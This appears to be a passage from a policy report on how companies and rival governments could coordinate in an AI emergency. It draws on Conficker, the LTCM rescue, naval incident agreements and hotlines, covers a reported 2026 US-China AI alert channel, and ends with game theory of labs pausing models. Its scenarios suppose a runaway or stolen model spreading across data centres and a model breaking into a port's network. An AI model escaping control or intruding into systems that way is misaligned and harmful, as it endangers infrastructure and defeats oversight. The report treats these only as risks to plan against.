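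Within weeks, the worm's author responded with a new version that generated 50,000 addresses a day under about 110 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the Department of Homeland Security, found that the working group had less than three weeks to organise before the new version began using these addresses on 1 April. ICANN had never tried to reach all the national registries in an emergency, and some of its contact details for them were wrong.

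The group clearly blocked most of the addresses on 1 April, and doing so across more than a hundred countries was a remarkable feat for volunteers. But the review's conclusion that the group blocked every address seems too strong. By the review's own account, a few registries thought that blocking would break their national rules, and Piscitello reported that some refused to act without a court order. He also wrote that ICANN's staff and the group's members doubted that every registry would take part in time.

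In March the group missed a few addresses through human error (the review gives both two and three), and more machines downloaded the new version, bringing the total to nearly a million. The new version could pass updates directly from one infected machine to another, without using web addresses. On 7 April the author used this route to install spam software and a program that frightened people into buying fake antivirus protection. The group made almost no progress in cleaning infected computers, and nobody identified the author.

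Most members thought they had achieved their main aim of keeping the author from using the millions of machines with older versions for a major attack. But the Rendon Group relied heavily on interviews with fifteen members, who also reviewed the draft. The author's intentions are also unknown and may never have gone beyond fraud. The members did make those machines much harder to use, and for longer than any earlier effort of the kind.

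The group worked by consensus. T.J. Campana of Microsoft led it at first, and Rodney Joffe of Neustar later took over, but neither could give orders. One member said, "we couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Members competed for publicity and worried that rivals would use the data to sell clean-up services, so they stored it at Georgia Tech, a university most of them considered neutral, and signed agreements on who could use it. By late March at least 300 people were on the mailing list, far too many to make decisions together, so a core of about a dozen took over the main decisions and subgroups handled the rest.

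Governments played a smaller part than the companies. The Chinese authorities quickly agreed to block addresses ending in .cn, which surprised members, who had expected trouble. According to some analysts, the authorities even took over addresses that already had owners, without investigating them first. Sharing data between China and the United States was harder and caused friction within the group.

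American officials mostly listened. Several law enforcement agencies had people on the mailing lists, but members complained that officials received information without sharing any, and some found that officials had copied their research into classified briefings without credit. The American government helped indirectly by funding SRI International, a research institute whose analysis of the worm was essential. Members disagreed about whether they had wanted more government involvement. Several thought American leadership would have politicised the effort and made foreign cooperation harder.

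### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that made enormous bets with borrowed money, lost over 90 per cent of its capital between January and September 1998, according to *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000) by GAO, Congress's auditors. More than 75 firms had lent to the fund or traded with it. If it defaulted, each would want to sell the assets it held as security before the others did. William McDonough, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress in *Statement by William J. McDonough* (1998) that if they all sold at once, prices would plunge and some markets might stop working for a day or more. The New York Fed had no legal authority over the fund.

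The partners of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management called the New York Fed on Friday 18 September 1998 to arrange a briefing on the fund's position, and a Fed team inspected it on Sunday. On Tuesday morning the Fed invited Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, which it thought knew the most about the fund, to a meeting, and the group soon added the Swiss bank UBS. The four firms drafted a plan for the creditors to buy most of the fund together. The Fed brought in a wider group of firms that evening.

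The talks were due to resume at ten on Wednesday, but McDonough suspended them because a group of investors led by Warren Buffett had offered to buy the fund outright. The offer lapsed at 12.30. The banks resumed talks at one o'clock and reached an agreement about five hours later. Without it, the fund could not have met demands for payment on Thursday, according to *A Hedge Fund Falters, So the Fed Persuades Big Banks* (Raghavan and Pacelle, *Wall Street Journal*, 1998).

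Merrill Lynch proposed that each firm contribute about $250 million. The firms announced in turn what they would pay. Most accepted the proposed amount, but a few offered only about $100 million, saying they had little at stake. The total came to about $3 billion, roughly $500 million short. The firms took a break and pressed the holdouts, without much success. In the end the largest contributors added $50 million each.

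According to GAO, Bankers Trust, Barclays, Chase Manhattan, Credit Suisse First Boston, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley, Salomon Smith Barney and UBS ultimately paid about $300 million each. Société Générale paid about $125 million, and Lehman Brothers and Paribas about $100 million each. Fleming and Liu, in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, give the total as $3.625 billion, in return for which the fourteen firms received 90 per cent of the fund. The firms had their money back by the end of 1999.

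Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole paid nothing. If each had paid $250 million, the first round would have come very close to the target. Their refusal therefore cost the eleven largest contributors up to $50 million more each, a fifth of what they had first offered. The rescue still went ahead because the others could make up the difference.

Only some of the firms' individual motives are on record. Jon Corzine of Goldman Sachs told the meeting that his firm was paying because of the danger to the financial system, not because of its own exposure. Jamie Dimon of Salomon Smith Barney argued that nobody could know how large that danger was, so there was no point in taking the chance. David Komansky of Merrill Lynch acknowledged that there were better uses for the money but said that firms sometimes had to step up. When GAO later asked the fourteen firms for their reasons, some mentioned their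 own potential losses, and most said that a collapse could have harmed many markets. Bankers have a reason to stress the public interest when talking to auditors, and both motives favored contributing.

GAO did not report why the two firms refused. Bear Stearns settled the fund's trades, so it could see the danger better than most and could demand cash to protect itself. On Tuesday it demanded a $500 million payment, which set off the rescue, according to The Independent's *Bear Stearns' $500m call triggered LTCM crisis*. It may have felt it had already limited its losses. Officials do not appear to have punished it, and when Bear Stearns itself was close to collapse in 2008, the New York Fed helped finance its sale to J.P. Morgan.

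McDonough insisted that no Fed official had pressured anyone, though he told Congress that his involvement was "as close to the edge as any central banker should ever go". GAO found no evidence of direct pressure but thought that a call from the Fed might have created some indirectly. The Fed regulated three of the fourteen firms, and at least ten of the fourteen had merger or other applications that needed its approval then or later. Fed officials believed that the creditors would probably not have managed to work together without them.

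Critics in Congress thought the Fed had gone too far. James Leach, chairman of the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services, complained in the committee's *Hedge Fund Operations* (1998) that the Fed had helped preserve a fund that would normally have failed. He added that the Fed's involvement did not exempt the fund's new owners from antitrust law. Antitrust law similarly limits AI companies that make joint plans.

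### What made the conveners effective

A convener brings the others together and proposes a plan but cannot order them to follow it. The New York Fed fits this description best. The Coast Guard also convened the others but had some power of command, and in the Conficker group several organisations shared the convener's role.

| | Deepwater Horizon | Conficker | Long-Term Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
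| Convener | Coast Guard | Microsoft and Neustar, with ICANN as go-between | New York Fed |
| Legal backing | A federal official could direct BP | No power over members; ICANN could waive its own fees and rules | No power over the fund; regulated three of the banks |
| Time available | Almost three months until the well was capped | Under three weeks to prepare for the new version, then open-ended | Five days from the fund's call to the agreement |
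| Exposure to common loss | BP faced huge costs; the Gulf states faced the damage | Widely shared but hard to measure | Large for most creditors, and easy to express in dollars |
| Treatment of holdouts | Orders, limited by the need for BP's help | Persuasion; some registries stayed out or later left | Pressure from the other banks, which then paid more |

The New York Fed had no money in the fund, so it could halt the banks' talks for Buffett's bid without seeming to favour its own position. A bank that did the same would have raised suspicions, particularly since Goldman Sachs was one of Buffett's partners in the bid. The Fed also stayed out of the bargaining over terms. It helped mainly by getting the right people into one room with a deadline, when each had reason to wait for another to act.

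ICANN had much less leverage, but it knew whom to call and could remove an obstacle that no security firm could. It has since created a standing procedure that lets registries request contract waivers during a security emergency. Several of the group's members also wanted a paid staff of two to five people to keep track of the daily work, which volunteers were doing on nights and weekends. The staff would have cost little compared with the harm from a missed address.

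### What carries over to AI companies

The AI equivalent of BP is a company that has lost control of its own model. The company would understand the model best but would have commercial and legal reasons to play down the danger. It would probably be a mistake to remove the company from the response, or to rely on it for the only estimate of how far the model had spread. Outsiders could see BP's oil on video, but they might see nothing of a runaway model without the company's logs and engineers able to interpret them. A government would therefore want to arrange access to both beforehand.

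The response to Conficker is the most encouraging precedent for technical cooperation between competitors. Many of the people involved already knew and trusted one another from earlier efforts, as many engineers at AI companies do. AI companies could also copy the neutral data store, the small core group and the agreed rules on publicity. The Chinese response suggests that even rival states may help when the request is narrow and technical and the threat affects them too. But registries gave up very little by blocking unused web addresses, and some still grew tired of it within a year. A company asked to suspend its best-selling model would give up far more.

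The banks' rescue is a poorer guide to handling an AI emergency than its speed suggests. The banks were all creditors of the same failing fund, whereas an AI company might gain customers from a rival's disaster. They also had to contribute only money, so fourteen firms could cover for two that refused. If a stolen model is running in several data centres and one owner refuses to shut it down, the other owners can't compensate by shutting down more of their own machines. The Conficker group faced a similar problem because a few missed addresses were enough to let the worm's author reach infected computers. When each participant controls something the others can't replace, a convener has to persuade all of them or find somebody with legal power over any who refuse.

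A convener like the New York Fed would also be hard to find for an international AI crisis. The banks took its invitation seriously because they dealt with the Fed constantly and expected to need its goodwill again. A government might have similar influence with AI companies at home, but not with those in a rival state. ICANN worked across borders partly because nobody saw it as acting for one side, and because it asked for little.

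## Do rival states keep to agreements on crisis conduct?

Unlike coalition members, who want the same side to win, the American and Soviet navies spent much of the Cold War preparing to fight each other. Yet in 1972 they agreed on how their captains should behave when they met at sea, and the captains mostly complied. The United States and China have since made similar promises about ships, aircraft and telephone lines, with poorer results. In September 2026 they also agreed to set up an incident channel for AI, a standing line with named contacts for telling another government or company about a serious incident.

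### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft routinely harassed each other at sea. Destroyers cut across each other's bows, aircraft flew low over carriers, and crews trained their guns on passing ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American carrier and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. John Warner, the American navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

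Most of the agreement was ordinary seamanship. Captains had to keep well clear of the other side's ships. Those shadowing a fleet had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and could not obstruct its manoeuvres. Crews could not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots could not stage mock attacks or perform aerobatics over ships. Each government also promised three to five days' public warning of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused, and the final text left distances to the captains' judgement.

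The American and Soviet navies added special signals to the existing international code, so that a Soviet captain who spoke no English could tell an American ship that he intended to pass it on its port side. A navy with a complaint about an incident took it to the other's naval attaché instead of going through the foreign ministries. Once a year, officers from one navy travelled to the other's capital, where the two sides privately reviewed the year's alleged violations, often with photographs and charts.

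Neither navy published a full count of incidents, so the size of the agreement's effect is uncertain. John Lehman, navy secretary under Ronald Reagan, said in the 1980s that there were far fewer incidents than in the 1960s. The hardest test came early, in October 1973, when the Arab-Israeli war brought roughly 150 American and Soviet ships into the Mediterranean and Soviet ships practised attacks on American carriers for several days. There was no serious collision and neither fleet fired a shot, though both governments had strong reasons to be careful that month even without an agreement.

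Ships sometimes violated the agreement. In 1984 the Soviet carrier Minsk fired flares at an American frigate, and some of them hit it. The agreement also barely covered submerged submarines, one of which collided with the carrier Kitty Hawk the same year, and it did not settle where each side's ships had a right to sail. In 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that had entered waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage that Moscow denied.

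The arrangement lasted after relations soured, which détente can't explain, though it could explain some of the early improvement. The navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In 1985, a Soviet sentry shot and killed an American officer in East Germany. A quarrel over how warmly to receive the Soviet delegation then delayed that year's review, but the reviews continued.

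The navies had good reasons to comply. By 1970 the Soviet Union had a large ocean-going fleet of its own to protect. The agreement was a form of deconfliction that required little of captains, who could still patrol and spy wherever they liked. The victim of a violation could see it happen, photograph it, complain and, if necessary, retaliate in kind soon afterwards. The people reviewing the complaints were sailors, who shared an interest in safety at sea and did not have to defend their concessions in public.

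### American and Chinese ships

The first agreement between the United States and China on safety at sea, signed in January 1998, provided for meetings but gave captains no rules or signals to use. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American aircraft made an emergency landing, and China held its crew of 24 for eleven days.

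In April 2014 the US and Chinese navies joined others from around the Pacific in adopting the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which has similar signals and a similar list of actions to avoid to those in the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The US and Chinese defence ministries signed a similar memorandum that November and added rules for encounters between aircraft a year later. Neither document is legally binding, and the code covers naval ships but not the coast guard vessels and fishing militias that China often uses to press its claims.

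The rules have not ended dangerous encounters. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer Decatur in the South China Sea. In 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. These are American figures, and Beijing blames the American patrols. American admirals have also said most encounters at sea are professional, so the code may be doing some good that goes unreported.

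The main difference from 1972 is probably that American forces operate close to China's coast far more often than Chinese forces operate close to America's. American and Soviet ships shadowed each other in many of the same seas, so each navy gained from rules that made shadowing safer. China objects to much of the American surveillance near its coast, and some Chinese officers therefore see rules that make it safer as help for an activity they want to stop. The maritime safety talks are also easy to cancel. China called them off in August 2022, along with other military contacts, to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024.

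### Pirates off Somalia

Some of the same governments worked together much better against pirates. In 2008 Somali pirates were seizing merchant ships in the Gulf of Aden and holding their crews for ransom. NATO, the European Union and an American-led partnership called the Combined Maritime Forces each sent a task force. China, India, Japan, Russia and others sent warships under national command, and most did not intend to place them under anyone else's.

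In December 2008 the Combined Maritime Forces began hosting meetings in Bahrain called Shared Awareness and Deconfliction, or SHADE. Shipping companies and any navy involved could attend. No treaty established the meetings, and they could not bind anyone. The three multinational forces shared the job of convening them.

The naval officers discussed practical matters, such as who would patrol which part of the recommended shipping corridor. Convoys were a particular problem because China, India and Japan each escorted merchant ships through the gulf on their own timetables, so two convoys might leave on the same day and none on the next two days. From 2012 the three navies took turns publishing a timetable for three months at a time, and the other two arranged theirs around it. Ships at sea could also exchange messages over Mercury, an unclassified chat network open to navies that would never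 have given one another access to their military systems.

Somali piracy then collapsed, from 237 attacks in 2011 to 75 in 2012 and 15 in 2013, according to the International Maritime Bureau, which collects reports from shipping companies. SHADE does not deserve most of the credit. During the same years shipowners hired armed guards, fitted razor wire and told captains to speed up in dangerous waters, and the naval patrols might have deterred many pirates even with badly arranged timetables. But navies that distrusted one another, including those of India and China, did adjust their plans to each other's for years without a shared commander.

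Cooperation was easier because none of the governments wanted the pirates to win and none had to share much valuable information. Convoy timetables weren't secret, since merchant captains needed them to join. Warnings about AI may be more sensitive, because a lab that describes how its runaway model behaves may also reveal what the model can do and how the lab detects it.

### Hotlines

An agreement on conduct may not help if neither government can find out what the other is doing. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes how slowly messages travelled during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled giving urgent telegrams to a courier and praying that he would not "stop to chat on the way with some girl". The following year, the two governments set up a direct link that used teleprinters rather than telephones.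 Operators at each end tested it every hour with passages of literature and other harmless text.

During the Six-Day War of June 1967, American and Soviet leaders exchanged about twenty messages over the Moscow–Washington hotline. In one, the United States explained that American aircraft leaving a carrier in the Mediterranean were going to help the Liberty, an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked. Without that message, Soviet officers watching the aircraft might have concluded that the United States was entering the war.

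The United States and China opened a line between their leaders in 1998 and a military one, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008, but both have a poor record in crises. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that American calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after two crises, the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's campaign against Serbia and the 2001 Hainan collision. China left the military line dormant during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and again in 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. China never formally suspended the military line, but made it practically useless by cancelling related talks. Even when relations are good, a call on that line requires 48 hours' notice.

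The public record may make these hotlines look worse than they are. Ruhl points out that most crisis communications are classified, and that nobody can observe how the same crisis would have gone without a hotline. He cites one apparent success, from 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly assured his Chinese counterpart over the military line that none was coming.

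These failures all happened during disputes. Beijing considered itself the injured party in 1999 and 2022, and each government blamed the other in 2001 and 2023. Answering promptly can look like accepting the caller's version of events, while a government can show displeasure by staying silent, with no immediate consequences. A line that depends on goodwill is therefore most likely to fail when the governments are quarrelling, which is also when they are most likely to misread each other. The hourly tests on the Moscow line could not force a leader to reply, but they ensured that someone was always at the machine and that using it required no political decision.

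An AI emergency might give Beijing a better reason to answer an American call. A stolen model spreading through both countries' networks would threaten China directly, whereas the Belgrade bombing was already over when the Americans called. But Chinese officials would have this reason to answer only if they believed the American account of what was happening.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

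After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal gangs. The first official conversation took place in September, during trade talks in New York led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the talks produced a proposal for an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed the idea a few days later at the White House.

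Each government published its own account of the agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side, and they are almost identical. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and an agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing "in November 2026".

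The difference in names could cause trouble later because, outside the Trump administration, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people. A Chinese official reading the American text literally might conclude that it doesn't cover a break-in by an ordinary commercial model. The texts otherwise match, which is encouraging because it suggests that officials negotiated the wording together.

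On 10 November Bessent described the plan more fully in a speech in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge of them. Under the plan, either government could quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models. He warned that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide". ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan did not commit either country to slow its AI development.

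A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) compared the public statements and found that neither government had named the people who would staff the channel, defined which incidents would qualify, or specified what the recipient of an alert should do. China's summary also omitted the work on testing and human control that Bessent had described.

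Suppose an American lab discovers that one of its models has broken into a Chinese port's network. Without an agreed threshold for disclosure, the US government has to decide whether to admit the intrusion, and its lawyers will probably advise waiting for more facts. Meanwhile, the port's engineers trace the intrusion to the United States. Christopher LaRoche of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* warned, according to an EconoTimes summary, that a government could mistake this kind of technical accident for an attack. Nobody in Beijing has yet promised to acknowledge an alert, even one that arrives in time, or to preserve the port's logs.

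### Shenzhen, November 2026

It is unclear whether officials held the exchange due in November. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) suggested in September that this meant the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The leaders met on 19 November and discussed AI. But neither Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) nor AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reported Bessent's television interview after the meeting, mentioned a separate session of the dialogue or any progress on the channel.

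Bessent also told his interviewer that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be able to launch a major military operation by itself. This would go further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Xinhua, however, Xi said only that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Without a common text, it is hard to know whether China accepted the military commitment as Bessent described it. A commitment about weapons also wouldn't do much to help an engineer trying to report a runaway commercial model.

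Trump has shown little interest in anything broader than the alert system he agreed to in September. He said then that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the APEC meeting he opposed global regulation that might control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate. The two leaders do differ, but the difference is easy to overstate, because Trump could reject global rules and still want a telephone call if a Chinese model escapes. According to China's account of the meeting, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence".

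The channel's tie to the trade relationship is a more immediate problem. The first AI conversation took place within the trade talks, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry expected to handle the follow-up there too. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. If China wanted to retaliate against such a step, it could postpone the AI talks, much as it cancelled the maritime talks in 2022, and lose little by doing so. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs still unsettled.

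### A channel that could survive a quarrel

Karson and Koh wrote their proposal before the September agreement, and much of it reads like an attempt to avoid repeating the history of the two telephone lines. They would put the channel in civilian agencies, because military contacts are usually among the first to be suspended in a diplomatic dispute. The State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that already tests the leading labs' models. The Chinese foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI there. Each side would then have diplomats who can handle a delicate message and technical staff who can tell whether it makes sense.

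The proposed channel would cover only discrete events in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. It would exclude gradual problems and attacks clearly attributable to a state, which the governments would handle elsewhere. Messages would contain technical facts, not accusations or intelligence. Participation would be voluntary, and the governments would use the channel regularly for routine exchanges so that it would be working when they needed it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before a crisis.

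This is a sensible design, and it shares several features with the 1972 agreement, including regular contact between specialists and a subject that excludes most of the wider rivalry. The exclusion of state attacks is hard to apply, however, because in the first hours of an incident nobody may know whether a model is acting on its own, for a criminal or for a government. An official who suspects the other side might stay silent for fear of revealing what investigators have found. The sender would have to be able to report the known facts without saying who was responsible, and the recipient would have to accept that later evidence might change the answer.

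The channel also depends on what governments learn from their own companies. If a lab hides an incident or is slow to understand it, its government has nothing to send. Karson and Koh acknowledge that neither country has a mature domestic system for reporting AI incidents, though China's national emergency plan now covers such incidents. They argue that waiting for mature systems would take too long. They also worry that Beijing might demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has over earlier channels, but they think neither side can demand much if both fear the same accidents. That argument is more convincing for two navies with ships in the same waters than for AI, because if one country's labs have most of the serious accidents, its officials will have to make most of the embarrassing calls.

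### Can the channel go beyond notification?

Ruhl proposes that the governments share more information under an agreement modelled on the 1971 American-Soviet accord on nuclear accidents, which also required warnings of some planned missile launches. An AI version might include notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. This would help each side distinguish a planned event from an accident, but it would also reveal how far ahead the other was. Such an agreement seems unlikely while both governments treat their lead, or their progress in catching up, as a matter of national security.

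A duty to act on an alert would be harder still. If Washington asked Beijing to shut down a stolen model running in a Chinese data centre, American officials could not see whether the operators had complied or had copied the weights first, whereas a captain in 1972 could see where the other ship's guns were pointing. Chinese officials would have to consider whether the request was meant to disable a legitimate competitor. A binding duty would also give either government something valuable to withhold in the next dispute. The proposal avoids these problems because it includes no enforceable commitments.

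A government warned of a threat to its own networks has its own reasons to respond, as China's did against the Conficker worm. But a government that sees no danger to itself, or sees an advantage in the other state's trouble, may not act on the warning.

Rival governments could accept some minor obligations that go beyond a bare alert but stop short of a duty to shut systems down. Each side could promise to acknowledge a message within an hour, to keep the relevant logs, and not to treat a warning as an admission of guilt. These promises would resemble the rules of 1972 more than the arrangements for a joint operation, and a government could keep them without trusting the other very much. The promise to acknowledge messages would be the easiest to check. If the two governments sent each other test messages every day, each would learn well before an emergency whether the other still replied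 during a dispute over chips.

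## When is it rational to follow a shared plan that nobody can enforce?

The promises that rival governments have kept mostly required little of them, whereas a company that suspends a valuable AI model while its competitors continue makes a real sacrifice. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show which plans the participants would follow willingly. A plan needs no enforcer if it is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

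### Three games for two labs

In each table below, two labs choose at the same time. Each cell gives the row lab's payoff first and the column lab's payoff second. The numbers are illustrative.

In a game of pure coordination, the players want exactly the same thing. For example, two labs that want to compare evidence about a stolen model both need their engineers to be waiting on the same secure channel.

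| | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| **Channel A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Channel B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A shared intent can solve this problem completely. One line naming channel A is enough, because neither lab gains anything by ignoring it.

In the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose two labs find the same dangerous flaw in their models, and fixing it safely requires both to pause.

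| | Pause | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 10, 10 | −5, 2 |
| **Carry on** | 2, −5 | 2, 2 |

Each lab will pause if it is sure the other will pause, and carry on if it is sure the other will carry on, so both labs pausing and both carrying on are equilibria. A shared intent can help by giving each lab a reason to expect the other to pause, but a lab that is unsure of this might still carry on, even though it would prefer a joint pause.

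In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that carries on while its rival pauses also takes the rival's customers.

| | Pause | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Carry on** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A lab now does better by carrying on, whatever the other lab does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the other carries on. Both labs therefore carry on and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both pausing. If they play only once, a shared intent does not change this outcome. Reassurance can even backfire, because with these numbers a lab gains 2 by carrying on when it is certain that its rival will pause, but only 1 when it is certain that its rival will carry on.

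In game theory, T is the temptation to defect while the other player cooperates, R is the reward for joint cooperation, P is the punishment for joint defection, and S is the payoff for cooperating alone. R is greater than T in a stag hunt, while T is greater in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) held R at 3, P at 1 and S at 0 while raising T from 1 to 5, and the stag hunt became a prisoner's dilemma when T reached 3. Two labs facing the same technical danger could be in either game, depending on how easily customers can switch between them. Reducing what a lab can gain from its rival's pause might therefore do more good than a better-worded pledge.

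### Five labs and a pause

A stag hunt gets harder as the number of hunters grows. Suppose five labs have the flaw, and the danger passes only if all five pause. A joint pause is worth 10 to each lab. Pausing while any other lab carries on costs 5, and carrying on is worth 2 whatever the others do. If p is the probability that all four others pause, a lab does at least as well by pausing when

10p − 5(1 − p) ≥ 2, so p ≥ 7/15, or about 0.47.

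A lab needs only slightly less than even odds that all four rivals will pause, but this requires much higher confidence in each one. If the rivals decide independently and each pauses with probability q, the probability that all four pause is q⁴, which reaches 7/15 only when q is about 0.83. A lab that thinks each rival is 75 per cent likely to pause will put the chance that all four do at 32 per cent, and so will not pause itself. If the other labs reason the same way, no lab will pause.

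*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) used the same all-or-nothing rule in a game for ten AI agents. Each agent received a payoff of 20 if all ten hunted the stag, 12 if it hunted a hare, and nothing if it joined a failed stag hunt. Hunting the stag was therefore justified only if an agent thought each of the other nine was at least about 94 per cent likely to join.

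A plan is much easier to follow if it still works when one participant drops out. If the pause worked with any four of the five labs, each lab would need only about 60 per cent confidence that each rival would pause. But every lab might then hope to be the one that keeps operating. Two banks similarly left the other fourteen to pay for the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management.

The 83 per cent figure also depends on the four rivals deciding independently. If they would all respond to the same public event, so that either all pause or none does, 47 per cent confidence that they will pause is enough. This is a good reason to tie a plan to a trigger, an observable event that the labs agree in advance will set off a stated action, instead of leaving each lab to judge the danger for itself.

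### When rivals meet again and again

Labs and governments deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish a broken promise later. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) called repetition an enforcement mechanism because it can sustain cooperation that would be impossible in a single encounter.

Suppose two labs play the prisoner's dilemma every year, and each pauses until the other carries on, after which it never pauses again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be a next year to play. A lab that keeps cooperating receives R every year, worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A lab that cheats gets T once and P every year afterwards, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

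R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ must be at least 0.5, so a lab that cares half as much about next year as about this one has just enough reason to cooperate. If T rises to 20, δ must be at least 17/19, or about 0.89. The larger the prize for cheating, the closer δ has to be to 1. A decisive prize makes cooperation even harder to sustain, because the formula assumes that the other lab can punish the cheat. If carrying on for a few more months would put one lab permanently out of reach, the other could never impose P on it, and even a very patient lab might cheat.

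A belief that the contest is nearly over has a similar effect. Suppose a lab would value next year's payoff at 0.95 if it were certain to receive it, and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the rivalry will continue on similar terms. Its δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, which is enough to support cooperation when T is 5 but not when T is 20. If the lab comes to think, rightly or wrongly, that the chance is only 50 per cent, δ falls to about 0.48, and cooperation fails even when T is 5.

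If everyone knows which round is the last, cooperation can fail in that round and, because people anticipate this, in the earlier ones too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives David Hume's example of two farmers who need each other's help to harvest crops that ripen at different times. The farmer with the later crop expects her neighbour to have no reason to help once his corn is in, so she does not help him, and both lose part of their crop. A lab that lends its engineers to a rival in an emergency likewise risks getting no help in return, unless both labs expect to need help again.

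Cheating that takes time to detect is also harder to deter. If a lab can cheat for k years before its rival notices, δᵏ must meet the threshold that previously applied to δ. With T back at 5, a two-year delay raises the required δ from 0.5 to about 0.71. Violations of the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea were usually visible at once, but a lab might be able to continue a training run in secret for months.

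A high δ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each lab expects the other to carry on every year, neither gains by stopping alone, so carrying on is also an equilibrium. The threatened punishment might also be hard to believe, because a lab that abandoned its own precautions in response to a rival's cheating would increase a danger it shares.

### Public and private warnings

A lab deciding whether to pause has to consider what the other labs know as well as what they want. Suppose a government calls five labs separately to give them the same warning. Each lab knows of the danger, but none knows whether the others do. If the government instead gives the warning on one call with all five, the danger becomes common knowledge, which means that every lab knows of it, knows that the others know, and so on.

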